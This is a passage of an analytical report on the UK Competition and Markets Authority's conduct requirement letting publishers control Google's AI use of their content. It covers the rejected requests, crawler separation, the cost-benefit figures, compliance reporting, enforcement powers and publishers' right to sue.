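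The point about comparison matters more to someone choosing between AI assistants than to a publisher. A magazine deciding whether to stay in AI Overviews needs to know how often they misreport sources, regardless of how other companies' products perform. But the magazine would learn little from an average for all AI Overviews about how Google treats the magazine's own articles, so it has probably not lost much.

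The CMA's decision to drop the product list may matter more. The draft Notes called for guidance listing the Google products that each control covered. Google argued that a list contradicted the CMA's preference for a general definition that would still apply as products changed. The CMA removed the list so that Google would not have to update it for every immaterial change.

But a general definition leaves publishers to work out which products Google-Extended covers, and two publishers could reach different answers. Having to work this out was their main complaint about Google-Extended. Google could have published a dated list of examples with the definition without limiting it. Google may still have to name some products when it describes each control's main exceptions.

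### Territorial scope and retaliation

In January the CMA defined a publisher as anyone who made content available on the web to people in the UK who use Google's search. Almost any public website in the world meets that test. The News Media Association and the Publishers Association asked the CMA to clarify the scope. Google was concerned that the rule could apply to a foreign publisher's content even when Google used it to answer someone outside the UK.

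The CMA solved this by applying the UK test to the reader instead of the publisher, and described the change as consistent with its original definition. The change benefits Google because it rules out the widest reading of the draft.

The CMA added a ban on retaliation in paragraph 9 because the other duties were limited to the UK, and Google might have punished a publisher abroad for opting out. Paragraph 3 of the draft already banned some retaliation by prohibiting Google from using ranking signals to demote withheld content and from presenting that content differently.

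Paragraph 9 is wider than the draft because it covers any attempt to prevent or penalise use of the controls, in any country. But it omits the draft's outright ban on presenting publishers' content differently. Under that ban, a publisher that lost its snippets would have had a strong claim without proving why Google removed them.

### Requests the CMA refused

The Professional Publishers Association (PPA) welcomed the changes on fine-tuning and page-level control but said that the CMA had not adopted other key recommendations. The CMA refused five main requests about the design and policing of the controls. It also declined to bring forward work on payment until it could see how the requirement worked.

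The BBC, the Financial Times and others wanted publishers to have separate controls for training, fine-tuning and grounding. Several respondents also wanted one control for AI Overviews and another for AI Mode. They argued that people use the two features differently, and that finer choices would make it easier to license content for particular uses.

The CMA feared that finer controls within search would be more onerous and too complicated, and it saw no evidence that they were necessary outside search. A publisher that wants to refuse only fine-tuning for search therefore has to use Google-Extended, which also stops the Gemini assistant from using its pages for grounding. The decision to include fine-tuning made the lack of separate controls more important.

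Sixteen respondents, including the Financial Times, Trainline and the travel search company Skyscanner, asked for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. This was the most common request about data. Google said that separate figures would be volatile and hard to compare over time.

In January the CMA doubted that publishers could act on separate figures for each feature, and it asked for evidence. Respondents said they could use the figures to adapt their content and commercial strategies to each one. In June the CMA still declined to require separate figures because it said the combined figures would let publishers use the controls effectively and improve their content's performance. This is one of its least well-explained refusals, since it did not say why the respondents' evidence failed to persuade it and it redacted the cause Google gave for the volatility.

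The CMA also declined to add crawl records or information on which queries led Google to use a publisher's content, because it thought the data it had already proposed was sufficient.

Several respondents wanted a formal complaints process for asking Google to correct mistaken attributions. The CMA thought this would be too onerous because of the size of Google's index. But the size of the index is a poor guide to the number of complaints, since a website would normally complain only after finding a mistake.

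The CMA relied partly on the "thumbs up" and "thumbs down" buttons below AI answers. Google receives hundreds of thousands of these responses a day worldwide and considers them in aggregate. This feedback can help Google find a common fault, but publishers do not get a reply. The CMA also noted that a publisher could withdraw the affected page. One publisher at the CMA's roundtable said that instant removal could be useful but was not a "nuanced tool", because publishers might want to investigate the underlying problem. A publisher that withdraws a page also loses any benefit from AI answers that use it correctly.

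In January the CMA had raised the more modest possibility of giving publishers a way to tell Google why they were withholding a page. Several respondents liked the idea because it could expose faults and help the CMA monitor compliance, but one warned about the burden on publishers. The CMA did not adopt this idea either.

Six of the respondents that objected to the exception for open-source datasets, including the Financial Times and the Guardian Media Group, proposed an explicit ban on these datasets. The CMA refused because Google's rivals can use the same datasets. It also made the related guidance slightly easier for Google to follow by adding "knowingly" to the statement in its Notes that Google should not pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out.

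The CMA itself had proposed an initial independent audit in January. Its staff told the roundtable that an outside party would test Google's controls with methods such as adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail). Seven respondents, including DMG Media and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, supported independent scrutiny. Some wanted it to continue after the first audit because they considered Google's systems too opaque for publishers to check.

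Google called a third-party audit inefficient and disproportionate, and said its internal processes should be enough to demonstrate compliance. The CMA decided that an initial audit was unnecessary because Google would have to submit an implementation plan and regular compliance reports. The CMA can commission an independent report later if it has concerns.

Without independent testing, the CMA may not discover a reason for concern. A compliance report can describe how Google intends a control to work, but an adversarial test could show whether AI answers still use a page that a publisher has withheld.

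## Why the CMA found the requirement proportionate

The Act lets the CMA impose a conduct requirement only if it considers the requirement proportionate. When it opened the consultation, the CMA listed the four questions it uses to decide this, which come from its own guidance:

- Is the requirement effective in achieving its aim?
- Is it no more onerous than it needs to be?
- If several options would be equally effective, is it the least onerous of them?
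- Does it avoid disadvantages that are disproportionate to its aim?

To show that the requirement would be effective, the CMA mainly explained its design: the controls give publishers a choice, and the information duties help them use it. The CMA also pointed to measures it had left out, such as separate controls for training and grounding outside search, to show that it had not asked for too much.

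The CMA needed financial evidence to answer the third and fourth questions. It had to explain why it rejected crawler separation, which many publishers preferred, and why the requirement was worth its cost.

### Crawler separation

The CMA considered a version of crawler separation in which Google would replace Googlebot with three crawlers: one for search indexing, one for training and fine-tuning AI models, and one for grounding AI answers. The magazine with the boiler guide could then allow the first and block the other two.

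Cloudflare (2026) made the most detailed case for having Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. It argued that publishers could then enforce their choice themselves with a firewall, which can block a crawler even if it ignores robots.txt. A firewall can't block Googlebot for AI while allowing it for search, because Google uses the same crawler for both. With separate crawlers, publishers could also see from their own records which one had visited and why, without relying on information from Google. Cloudflare has a commercial interest here, since it sells a tool for blocking AI crawlers.

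It also supplied data showing that, over December 2025 and January 2026, Googlebot reached about 1.7 times as many different pages as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 1.8 times as many as OpenAI's GPTBot and 167 times as many as PerplexityBot. Palmieri and Hufnagel add in *Google's AI advantage*, a Cloudflare blog post from January 2026, that among customers using the company's blocking tool, nearly seven times as many websites blocked other popular AI crawlers as blocked Googlebot and Bingbot, Microsoft's search crawler. This is good evidence that publishers feel unable to refuse Google, but it does not show that separate crawlers would help them more than a control that keeps search and AI apart.

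DMG Media, the Guardian Media Group and the News Media Association supported crawler separation, and the News Media Alliance called it the most proportionate way to achieve the CMA's aim. *Shaping Competition in the Digital Age*, another response to the consultation, reports that several participants at the February roundtable wanted it too. Microsoft and Chamber of Progress thought it disproportionate. Microsoft would have had reason to worry about the precedent, because Bingbot also combines search and AI crawling, according to Palmieri and Hufnagel.

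The CMA concluded that separating Google's crawlers and improving controls would be "comparably effective", mainly because separation would not let the CMA see what Google does with a page after collecting it. The search crawler would still collect a full copy of the boiler guide, which Google could pass to its AI systems internally. The CMA would therefore have to monitor Google's systems under either option.

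This largely answers Cloudflare's point about firewalls. A publisher that blocked Google's AI crawler would still depend on Google not to reuse the copy it collected for search. Separate crawlers would still have some advantages, including independent records of crawling and easier use of outside tools and licensing marketplaces, but the CMA did not think publishers needed these to make meaningful decisions. The CMA's case would have been stronger if it had kept the independent audit it proposed in January.

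The finding on effectiveness was important because the third question compares the burden only of equally effective options. Once the CMA had found the two options comparable, it favoured the less burdensome one. If it had agreed with Cloudflare that separation would work better, it would have had to ask whether the improvement justified the extra burden.

**Google's cost estimates.** Google told the CMA that separation would cost it more than £150 million a year, averaged over five years, for a second index, new systems for moving data, and running the extra crawler. It said that retraining its models would add significant costs, citing estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars, and that diverting engineers from other work would lose it billions of pounds a year. It estimated that websites and their hosting companies would pay hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Google cautioned that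 all these estimates were only directional.

Cloudflare called separating Google's crawlers "technically straightforward". It thought Google would mainly have to give them distinct names, such as Googlebot-search and Googlebot-train. It said the load on websites might even fall, because publishers would block the crawlers they did not want.

The CMA made its own rough estimate of what separate crawlers would cost websites. It started from Google's statement that its index exceeds 100 million gigabytes, and assumed that separate crawlers would increase Google's crawling by 30%, based on the scale of OpenAI's crawlers relative to Googlebot. If Google refreshes its index about once a month, that adds 30 million gigabytes a month. At $0.12 a gigabyte, websites would pay about $43 million a year, or roughly £32 million. The CMA assumed this cost would start in the second year, discounted it and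 averaged it over five years, which gives about £25 million a year. It doubled the data volume to get an upper figure of £50 million.

DMG Media and the Guardian Media Group pointed out that the cost per website is tiny, but the CMA was adding it up across the whole web. A better objection is that the CMA used Google Cloud's price for the first terabyte of data sent from Europe to North America, and a large publisher may well pay less. The CMA also made no deduction for websites that would block the AI crawlers.

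Palmieri and Hufnagel noted that Google already had "nearly 20 other crawlers" and took this as evidence that separation was feasible. Other respondents said these crawlers made Google's cost figures hard to believe. The Association of Online Publishers added that Microsoft and OpenAI already ran separate crawlers, though the claim about Microsoft is hard to reconcile with Cloudflare's description of Bingbot.

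The CMA replied that Google's other crawlers were too small to be a useful comparison. Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025. Googlebot-Image accounted for 3.3%, and the rest of Google's crawlers together accounted for 4.3%.

Both sides are partly right, because they were answering different questions. Google's existing crawlers show that it knows how to run several at once, which the CMA did not deny. But they provide little evidence of what it would cost to run a second crawler across the whole web.

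The cost of separating Google's crawlers depends on how complete the separation is. If Google only had to add names to robots.txt and could keep using one copy of each page, separation would cost little, but it would be much like the existing Google-Extended control. Letting publishers block AI crawlers from fetching pages at all, as Cloudflare wanted, would require Google to fetch many pages more than once.

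The CMA's ranking of the two options probably holds even if Google exaggerated. The CMA estimated that Google would spend an extra £30 million to £45 million a year on electricity, on top of the £25 million to £50 million for websites. Together these come to between £55 million and £95 million before Google builds anything, which is more than the CMA's upper limit for the controls. But the electricity estimate is very rough, because the CMA scaled it up by a factor of about 15,000 from the consumption of Common Crawl, a much smaller project that archives the web.

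Cloudflare asked the CMA to commit to imposing separation quickly if the controls failed. The CMA did not put that commitment in the requirement, though it can still propose separation later.

### The cost of the requirement

For the fourth question, the CMA compared the requirement with what would happen if Google kept its existing controls. The largest cost was for Google to develop a new control over AI answers in search. Google said this would involve "massive complexity". The CMA doubted that because Google already offers detailed controls such as nosnippet and had been considering more precise ones since at least April 2024. It still used the highest cost estimate the evidence supported, but withheld the figure from the published document.

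The information and attribution duties added up to £3.5 million a year. This included the cost of a public report on the factuality of AI answers, a requirement the CMA later dropped. The CMA put the upper limit of Google's total direct costs at "up to £40" million a year, giving a range to protect Google's confidential figures. It also said that its cost estimate fell within the range of its benefit estimates, which starts at £32 million, so the actual upper limit must be between £32 million and £40 million.

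The CMA expected the requirement to impose little cost on anyone other than Google. Very few publishers mentioned any costs. One said it might need new systems to manage the controls, but a publisher can avoid that expense by not using the controls.

Search users could lose out if many publishers withheld content and AI answers got worse. The CMA acknowledged that even a few extra seconds on each affected search could cost users time worth millions of pounds a year. It left this cost out of the £40 million because it thought the risk was low. Google's index is so large that it would often contain a substitute for a withheld page, and Google could pay for content it could not replace.

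### The benefit calculation

The CMA expected three benefits: more revenue for publishers, more web content for consumers, and stronger competition in search and AI assistants. It put figures only on the first two, by calculating what each would be worth if the requirement preserved 0.2% of the total.

For publishers, the total was their UK digital revenue. The lower estimate started with the £2.6 billion a year spent on open display advertising, the banners and similar ads that websites sell through automated markets. Publishers keep about 65% of it, or £1.7 billion. The CMA assumed they earn as much again from subscriptions and other sources, which gave about £3.5 billion.

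The higher estimate began with news publishers' digital advertising revenue of £592 million. The CMA doubled this to include other income. News accounts for about 13% of the time people spend online outside the large platforms, so the CMA used that share to scale the result up to the whole web, which gave about £9 billion.

For consumers, the CMA needed to estimate consumer surplus, the value people get from web content beyond what they pay for it. *The Value of the Internet for Consumers* (Pantea and Martens, 2014) put this at £33 billion to £121 billion a year in the UK. The CMA counted only the 29% of online time that people spend outside the 12 largest platforms, and adjusted for inflation.

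The table reconstructs the rest of the calculation. The CMA did not publish the two consumer totals after inflation, so they are calculated backwards from its results.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| UK publishers' digital revenue | £3.5 billion | £9 billion |
| 0.2% of that revenue | £7 million | £18 million |
| **Publisher benefit after discounting** | **£6 million** | **£17 million** |
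| Consumer surplus from online content | £33 billion | £121 billion |
| Share outside the largest platforms | £9.6 billion | £35 billion |
| The same in 2025 prices | about £14 billion | about £51 billion |
| 0.2% of that value | £28 million | £102 million |
| **Consumer benefit after discounting** | **£26 million** | **£94 million** |
| **Total per year** | **£32 million** | **£111 million** |

The CMA assumed no benefit in the first year and a constant benefit in the next four. It discounted future years at 3.5%, the Treasury's standard rate, which reduces the average annual benefit by about 8%.

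It also averaged the benefits over those four years but the costs over five. If both are averaged over five years, the benefits fall to between £26 million and £89 million a year. The CMA noted that its cost estimate was still below the midpoint of that range, about £57 million. But at the low end, the costs are higher than the benefits whether the benefits are averaged over four years or five.

The CMA thought the true benefits were larger because its estimate left several out. News can make voters better informed, and health information can prevent illness, but readers do not consider these wider effects when deciding what to read. Publishers might also get payment from Google, and the benefits would grow as AI answers appeared on more searches. The CMA also thought even a small improvement in competition would be valuable because so many people use search and AI assistants.

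### The 0.2% assumption

Consumer surplus makes up more than 80% of the total benefit in both estimates. If the CMA had counted only publishers' revenue, the benefits would have been well below the upper limit for costs.

The most important input is the 0.2%, because both halves of the calculation rise and fall with it. Had the CMA assumed 0.1%, the benefits would have been £13 million to £44 million a year over five years, and a cost of £40 million would have exceeded almost all of that range. At 0.4%, the benefits would have been £51 million to £178 million, entirely above the cost. The requirement breaks even at about 0.3% on the low estimates and 0.09% on the high ones.

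The CMA checked whether the 0.2% figure was plausible by working out how much traffic publishers would need to preserve to protect that share of revenue. It did not measure the figure itself. In its data from 13 news and press publishers, Google Search without Discover supplied about 28% of traffic. If revenue is proportional to traffic, preserving 0.2% of revenue means preserving about 0.7% of the traffic from Google Search. If AI Overviews appeared on a fifth of searches, and those searches sent a fifth of that traffic, publishers would need about 3.6% more visits from those searches.

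That sounds modest next to the nearly 40% fall in clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured, but their experiment removed the overview altogether. A publisher cannot do that by opting out, because Google can still write an overview from other websites, and readers may still not click.

When it assessed costs, the CMA said that people who search would lose little because Google could usually find the same information elsewhere. If so, the publisher of a standard boiler guide gains little by withholding it. A newspaper with an exclusive investigation has more to gain, but Google and its users also have more to lose. The CMA could reasonably expect low costs from replaceable content and high benefits from exclusive content, but it did not estimate how much of the web is of each kind.

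The consumer estimate has a similar weakness. The CMA valued the content it expected to preserve at the average value of all web content. If one of several hundred recipe sites closes, its readers lose much less than the average, because they can go to another. The loss could be far above average if a town's only local news site closes.

### Google's objection to the referral figures

Google argued that the CMA had overestimated how much of publishers' traffic comes from Google, and had therefore overstated the requirement's benefits. It also questioned the CMA's method and set out its evidence in a confidential annex.

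The CMA's benefit calculation does not use the referral share directly, but the share supports the 0.2% figure for preserved revenue. If Google supplied 14% of publishers' traffic instead of 28%, publishers would have to protect 1.4% of their visits from Google Search, rather than 0.7%, to preserve the same revenue. If they could still protect only 0.7% of those visits, they would preserve 0.1% of their revenue. The CMA also applied the 0.2% to consumers, so if it did the same with the lower figure, its whole benefit estimate would halve.

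The CMA replied in a footnote that the benefits it had not quantified were larger than any such overestimate. It therefore "did not consider it necessary to undertake further evidence gathering". It also noted that other respondents thought its estimate was too low because it left out businesses other than publishers.

This reply is weak as economics because the CMA compared an error with benefits without having measured either. It could have asked more publishers for their traffic data, which would have been easier than measuring the social value of news.

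Some of the unquantified benefits are also uncertain. KGI forecast only "marginal changes in market shares", which makes it harder to assume a large benefit to competition in search but does not rule out a large benefit to competition among AI assistants. The Computer and Communications Industry Association said that the CMA had overlooked possible harm to future innovation in search, which would be an unquantified cost.

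The reply is more persuasive as an answer to the CMA's fourth question, which is whether the disadvantages are out of proportion to the aim. The CMA can answer that without showing that measured benefits exceed measured costs, and it said in its introduction to the consultation that it did not usually try to quantify effects precisely. Google's annual cost would be small for a company of its size, while the aim concerns almost every website that UK users can find through search.

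The evidence on costs supports the CMA's finding of proportionality more than the CMA's footnote does. Google described the January proposals for a grounding control and a clearer Google-Extended as "achievable". Google then announced an opt-out in March, from which the CMA concluded that the burden was unlikely to be high.

That announcement also creates a difficulty for the CMA, because if Google would have built the control anyway, the requirement costs Google less but also benefits publishers less. The CMA had argued in January that a voluntary control would not solve the problem, because publishers would have no assurance about how Google applied it. On that view, the main benefit of the requirement is that Google must keep the control, explain it and not punish publishers for using it. This is a sensible reason to impose a binding rule, but the benefit is hard to express as 0.2% of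 the web's value.

### Fine-tuning and page-level control

The CMA widened the requirement after January but did not recalculate the costs and benefits. It reasoned that the benefits of each addition would outweigh its costs.

The CMA expected "modest" extra costs from applying the requirement to the training and fine-tuning of search models. Google could build on Google-Extended instead of adding another control, and some of the engineering would overlap with work on the grounding control. The CMA accepted that AI answers might get slightly worse if Google had less material for fine-tuning, but again thought the size of Google's index and its ability to pay for content would limit the effect. In return, publishers would have more reason to invest in good content, and Google would lose an advantage over rival developers.

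This argument is convincing for models that only write AI answers, but less so for models that also rank pages. Google had warned that it would probably have to duplicate those models, so it might have to pay for a second model even if it didn't have to build a new control. The CMA redacted part of its reasoning on these wider costs, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had an answer to this objection.

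Page-level control was a smaller change because the design whose costs and benefits the CMA had assessed in January already included it. The CMA expected that making it compulsory would increase the benefits.

The CMA also thought that narrowing the duties to content shown to people in the UK did not reduce the benefits much, because it had calculated the benefits only for that content. It found that most UK publishers' revenue still appeared to come from UK users. Some British publishers, however, also depend on readers abroad, whom the requirement does not cover. The Guardian earns 38% of its revenue overseas, and The Independent earns about a quarter of its revenue in the United States. The CMA also expected that removing the independent audit would lower Google's compliance costs.

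## How compliance is monitored, enforced and challenged

Most of Google's duties took effect on 3 December 2026, six months after the CMA imposed them. The duty to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI answers in search takes effect on 3 March 2027. The duties bind Google without any further step by the CMA, but enforcement starts only if the CMA acts on a suspected breach or someone who has suffered a loss sues.

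The CMA had taken no known enforcement step by 5 December 2026. Under section 26 of the Act, it can open an investigation only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that Google has already breached the requirement, so it could not have opened one before 3 December. The CMA's web page on the requirement, *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), listed no investigation when the CMA last updated it on 4 August.

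### The nominated officer

Under section 83, Google must appoint a senior manager as its "nominated officer", responsible for monitoring its compliance, cooperating with the CMA and ensuring that it submits its reports. The *Digital Markets Competition Regime Guidance*, the CMA's general guide to using its powers, adds that the officer should have enough visibility and control over decisions about the designated activity to secure compliance. A lawyer with no say over how Google designs search would probably not qualify. Google can appoint the same person for several conduct requirements.

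The CMA expected Google to name the officer and provide a written compliance plan within a month of 3 June. The plan should set out Google's internal policies, how it will check technically that its systems follow them, and who will oversee the work. Google does not have to publish the plan, so publishers may not have seen it before the duties took effect.

The CMA also expects the officer to report problems as soon as practicable, without waiting for the next scheduled report. This will matter more once reports become annual. If a control failed in mid-June 2027, the first scheduled report to cover the failure would not be due until July 2028.

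Under section 87, the CMA can fine the nominated officer for failing, without reasonable excuse, to prevent Google from breaking its reporting duties. The maximum fine is £30,000, plus £15,000 a day if the CMA adds a daily penalty. The officer does not face this fine if Google ignores publishers' choices but accurately reports doing so. Under section 99, a court can disqualify a company director over a breach of the requirement itself, but the nominated officer need not be a director.

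Giving the CMA materially false information is more serious. A person who does so knowingly or recklessly can go to prison for up to two years under sections 94 and 98. For acts done abroad, section 97 limits the offence to UK nationals, people who normally live in the UK and companies incorporated in the UK. An American officer who lives in California and approved a false report there would not commit the offence. The CMA could still fine Google up to 1% of its group's worldwide turnover for the false report and add daily penalties.

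### The compliance reports

| Period covered | Report due |
|---|---|
| 3 June to 3 December 2026 | 3 January 2027 |
| 4 December 2026 to 3 June 2027 | 3 July 2027 |
| 4 June 2027 to 3 June 2028 | 3 July 2028, and every year after that |

The first report covers six months, but most of the duties were in force only on the last day of that period, so it will mainly describe how Google prepared. The July 2027 report will be the first to cover months of actual compliance and the page-level control after its deadline. The CMA moved to annual reports after the first year on condition that it is generally satisfied with Google's compliance. It can change the schedule under section 84 by giving Google a new notice.

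In each report, the officer must explain how far Google has complied, with enough detail for the CMA to verify the explanation. The officer must also declare that they have taken reasonable steps to check that the report is complete and accurate. The CMA requires Google to include:

- a description of each control, including its technical basis and how publishers can get it;
- data on how publishers use each control, such as how many have used it and on how many pages or sites;
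- any new AI products, and how the controls apply to them;
- the steps Google took to test the controls, to avoid circumventing publishers' choices and to avoid penalising publishers for them;
- every version of the explanations it published for publishers;
- the engagement figures it gave publishers, and how these help them make decisions;
- compliance concerns that others raised, what Google found when it looked into them and what it did.

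The figures on use should be the most valuable part for outsiders, because only Google can count how many websites have opted out. The section on testing will probably be the weakest. The CMA mentions adversarial testing as an example but does not require it, and it dropped the independent audit it had proposed. Google must disclose the methods and results of any audit it commissions, but it could report that it had commissioned none.

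The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a non-confidential version of each report on its website. It will decide what this must contain after it receives the full report, and it has set no publication date. According to the CMA's guidance, a summary should let outsiders assess how far the firm is complying, and should identify any failures. How well publishers can check Google's account will depend on how much the CMA lets Google redact. A regional newspaper, for example, would learn less from a national total of opt-outs than from a breakdown by type of site.

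### Reviewing whether the requirement works

Under section 25, the CMA must keep under review whether Google is complying with the requirement and how effective it is, because publishers could gain little even if Google complies fully. The CMA must also consider whether to vary or revoke the requirement and whether to take enforcement action.

In its June decision, the CMA divided the evidence it will consider into usage and outcomes. For usage, it will look at which kinds of publisher adopt the controls and what stops others. For outcomes, it will examine impressions, clicks and referrals, along with any deals in which Google pays publishers. It may also count the links in AI answers or study how much readers trust them.

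Low use of the opt-out will be hard to interpret. If only 2% of publishers opted out, the others might be content with AI Overviews, afraid of losing traffic or unaware that they had a choice. Nor would high use prove that the requirement was working, because publishers might opt out and still lose readers to AI answers that Google writes from other sites. The CMA plans to ask publishers directly, which should help it tell these cases apart.

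The CMA will also watch for changes that could make the requirement less suitable, such as AI agents that use web content in new ways. If the CMA finds that the requirement is not working, it can vary it or impose another one. It must consult the public before imposing, varying or revoking a requirement.

Section 25 sets no date for a review. Steptoe, an international law firm, expects a formal one within two years. The CMA's guidance allows for an earlier review if, for example, the CMA receives well-evidenced submissions. A trade association that collected traffic data from its members could therefore help bring a review forward.

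### Evidence the CMA can demand

The CMA can use its formal powers to check what Google reports. Under section 69, it can send an information notice requiring Google or a third party to provide information. Under section 79, it can commission a report from a "skilled person", meaning an outside expert. It can appoint this expert itself or make Google appoint one approved by the CMA, and it can make Google pay in either case. It does not have to open an investigation first.

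A skilled person could do much of the work of the abandoned audit, including adversarial testing. Google would have to give that person any reasonable help needed, including access to information and services outside the UK.

Once the CMA is investigating a suspected breach, it has stronger powers. Under section 74, it can enter business premises without a warrant. It must normally give two working days' notice, but not if it reasonably suspects that the firm under investigation occupies the premises. If other powers have failed or probably would fail, it can apply under section 75 for a warrant to search premises. It cannot make anyone hand over legally privileged communications, such as confidential advice from Google's lawyers.

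The CMA can demand information that Google stores abroad, but it cannot search offices abroad, and under section 72 it cannot compel a person outside the UK to answer questions. This could hamper an investigation into retaliation, which may depend on why an engineer in California changed a ranking system. Unless the engineer agreed to speak to it, the CMA would have to rely on internal documents and Google's written answers.

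### From a complaint to an enforcement order

Suppose the newspaper that withheld its news directory in December finds in January 2027 that AI Overviews are still summarising its exclusive reports. The CMA expects Google to try to resolve such complaints with the people affected. The newspaper can also write to the CMA, which has invited publishers to describe, directly or through a trade association, their experience of Google's changes.

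Under its guidance, the CMA can hold talks with Google, send a letter setting out its concerns, or accept voluntary undertakings and require Google to appoint a trustee to monitor them, all without opening a formal case. When deciding whether to take this route, it may consider whether the problem was isolated or accidental and whether Google reported it promptly. This approach makes sense for a software fault that Google can fix within days, but it is less suited to a dispute over what the requirement means, because an informal settlement produces no finding of breach for other publishers to rely on.

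If the CMA does act formally, it follows these steps:

| Step | Section | Condition or time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Open a conduct investigation | 26 | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach |
| Make an interim enforcement order | 32 | An open investigation and a need to act before it ends |
| Accept a commitment from Google | 36 | The commitment makes it unnecessary to investigate that behaviour |
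| Announce its findings | 30 | Six months from the day Google receives notice of the investigation |
| Make a final enforcement order | 31 | A finding of breach, then as soon as reasonably practicable |

If Google received notice of an investigation on 1 February 2027, the CMA would have until 31 July to announce its findings, unless it extended the period under section 104. It must publish the notice and consider Google's response before finding a breach. It can close the case at any time without a finding, but must publish its reasons.

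**Interim orders.** A six-month investigation is quick for a competition case but very slow for a newspaper whose exclusive stories lose most of their value within a day or two. While it investigates, the CMA can make an interim order if it needs to prevent significant damage to a particular person or group, protect the public interest, or stop conduct that could make its later action less effective. For example, it could order Google to keep the newspaper's pages out of AI answers. It must normally let Google respond first, but it can skip this step if the delay would substantially weaken the order.

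**The countervailing benefits exemption.** Google may argue that its conduct does more good than harm. Under section 29, *Countervailing benefits exemption*, the CMA must close the investigation if Google persuades it of all of the following:

- the conduct benefits users or potential users of search;
- those benefits outweigh any harm to competition from the breach;
- Google could not achieve them without the conduct;
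- the conduct is proportionate to the benefits;
- it does not eliminate or prevent effective competition.

Google would probably fail on the third point if it had used withheld articles to write better AI answers, because it could have offered to pay for them. The exemption might help it more in a dispute about ranking. Suppose an update made search results much better for readers but disadvantaged sites that had opted out, and Google could not separate the two effects. The CMA would then have to weigh the benefit to readers against the harm to competition. A publisher's lost income would count as harm only if the publisher could show that the loss affected competition, for example by weakening the publisher against rivals that had stayed in AI answers.

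If the exemption applies, the Act treats Google as if the CMA had found no breach.

Google could instead offer a commitment to change its behaviour. If the CMA accepted it, the CMA could not go on to make a finding about that behaviour. The newspaper might therefore get a working control quickly, but no official decision that Google had broken the rule. The commitment would bind Google, and the CMA could fine Google for breaking it. The CMA could also reopen the case if circumstances changed materially, or if it had reasonable grounds to suspect that Google had broken the commitment or misled the CMA.

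**Final orders.** After finding a breach, the CMA can impose whatever obligations it considers appropriate to stop the breach, prevent another or address the damage. The power to address damage could be important if Google trained a model on articles that the newspaper had withheld. The Interpretative Notes make an allowance for content already in Google's search models, but it does not cover articles Google used after the publisher refused. The CMA could arguably order Google to retrain the model or stop using it in the UK. Google would no doubt reply that this was excessive for a few thousand articles among billions of documents.

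It is less clear whether "addressing any damage" would let the CMA order Google to compensate the newspaper. The phrase is broad enough to support that argument, but the Act separately lets publishers claim damages in court. The CMA cannot respond to a breach of this requirement with the Act's final offer mechanism, which settles disputes over payment, because that mechanism depends on a different kind of conduct requirement.

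An order lasts until the CMA revokes it or the designation ends, unless the CMA carries it over. Under section 23, the CMA can still act on an earlier breach by Google even after the requirement has ended.

### Penalties

The CMA can fine Google for breaching the requirement without reasonable excuse, even if it has not first made an enforcement order. Section 86 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* caps the fine at 10% of the whole group's worldwide turnover. The cap would be about £27.4 billion based on Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about £274 billion, the figure the CMA used when it designated Google.

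The penalty for breaching the requirement itself must be a fixed sum. If Google disobeyed an enforcement order or broke a commitment, the CMA could also charge up to 5% of the group's daily turnover for each day of the breach, or about £37 million a day on the 2024 figures. The CMA estimated that the whole requirement would cost Google at most £40 million a year, so a little over one day of penalties at the maximum rate would exceed that annual cost.

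A daily penalty accrues only from when the CMA serves a provisional penalty notice, and it normally stops accruing once Google complies. If an enforcement order or a commitment is in place, the CMA can also ask a court under section 100 to order Google to obey it. The CMA cannot do this on the basis of the requirement alone, so even an enforcement order that merely repeated the requirement's wording would give it stronger powers over Google.

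The CMA is unlikely to come near these limits for a first breach. It must have regard to a published policy on penalties, which the Secretary of State has to approve, and any fine would have to survive an appeal. A large fine would be easier to justify if Google had deliberately ignored publishers' choices than if it had misread an unclear part of the Notice.

### Claims by publishers

Under section 101, Google owes the duties in the requirement to anyone a breach may affect, including publishers. Anyone who suffers loss or damage from a breach can sue without waiting for the CMA to act. They can bring the claim in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court for competition cases, or in the ordinary courts, such as the High Court in England. They can seek damages or an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it). Norton Rose Fulbright's *Digital Markets, Competition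 and Consumers Act*, a law firm's guide, describes such a case as a claim for breach of statutory duty.

A French recipe site, for example, could sue if Google used pages it had withheld to answer people in the UK. Steptoe's example is a company that believes Google is penalising it for staying out of AI features.

Proving a breach may be easier than proving a loss. The newspaper might show that an AI Overview copied details found only in its withheld report. To win substantial damages, it would also have to show how many readers it lost as a result, and Google could reply that it would have written an overview from other sites anyway. The newspaper's case for damages would be strongest if nobody else had the story. An injunction would often be more useful, because it would stop the use and prevent further losses.

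A claim about ranking would be harder, since the publisher would need evidence from inside Google. A court can order Google to disclose relevant documents, but the publisher would have to pay for lawyers and experts to reach that stage. If the CMA had already found a breach, section 102 would require the courts to accept that finding once it was final, and the publisher would have to prove only its loss. A finding becomes final when the time for challenging it has passed or any challenge and appeal have ended, so Google could delay claims that depended on it by challenging it in the Tribunal.

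If 50,000 small websites each lost £300, their losses would total £15 million, but none of them would sue alone. In other competition cases, one representative can bring collective proceedings in the Tribunal for everyone affected. According to Dentons' *The DMCC Act* (2024), the Act did not extend this procedure to the digital markets rules. Dentons suggested that claimants might instead bring a collective case under Chapter II of the Competition Act 1998, but they would have to prove abuse of dominance.

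The right to sue is one of the main differences between a conduct requirement and a voluntary promise. Steptoe recounts that the CMA accepted voluntary commitments from Apple and Google about their mobile platforms on 10 February 2026. Both companies promised to be more transparent about how they review and rank apps and how they use developers' data, and Apple promised a way for developers to request access to features of its operating systems.

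The CMA can accept commitments under section 36 only while investigating a breach of a conduct requirement. It had not yet imposed any conduct requirements, so these were not section 36 commitments, and an app developer that Apple treated badly could not use section 101 to enforce them. If the promises failed, the CMA would have to consult on a conduct requirement and impose it before developers could sue. A publisher, by contrast, could sue Google from the day the Publisher Conduct Requirement took effect. If Google settled a future investigation of that requirement with a section 36 commitment, publishers could sue to enforce that too.

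### Challenges in the Competition Appeal Tribunal

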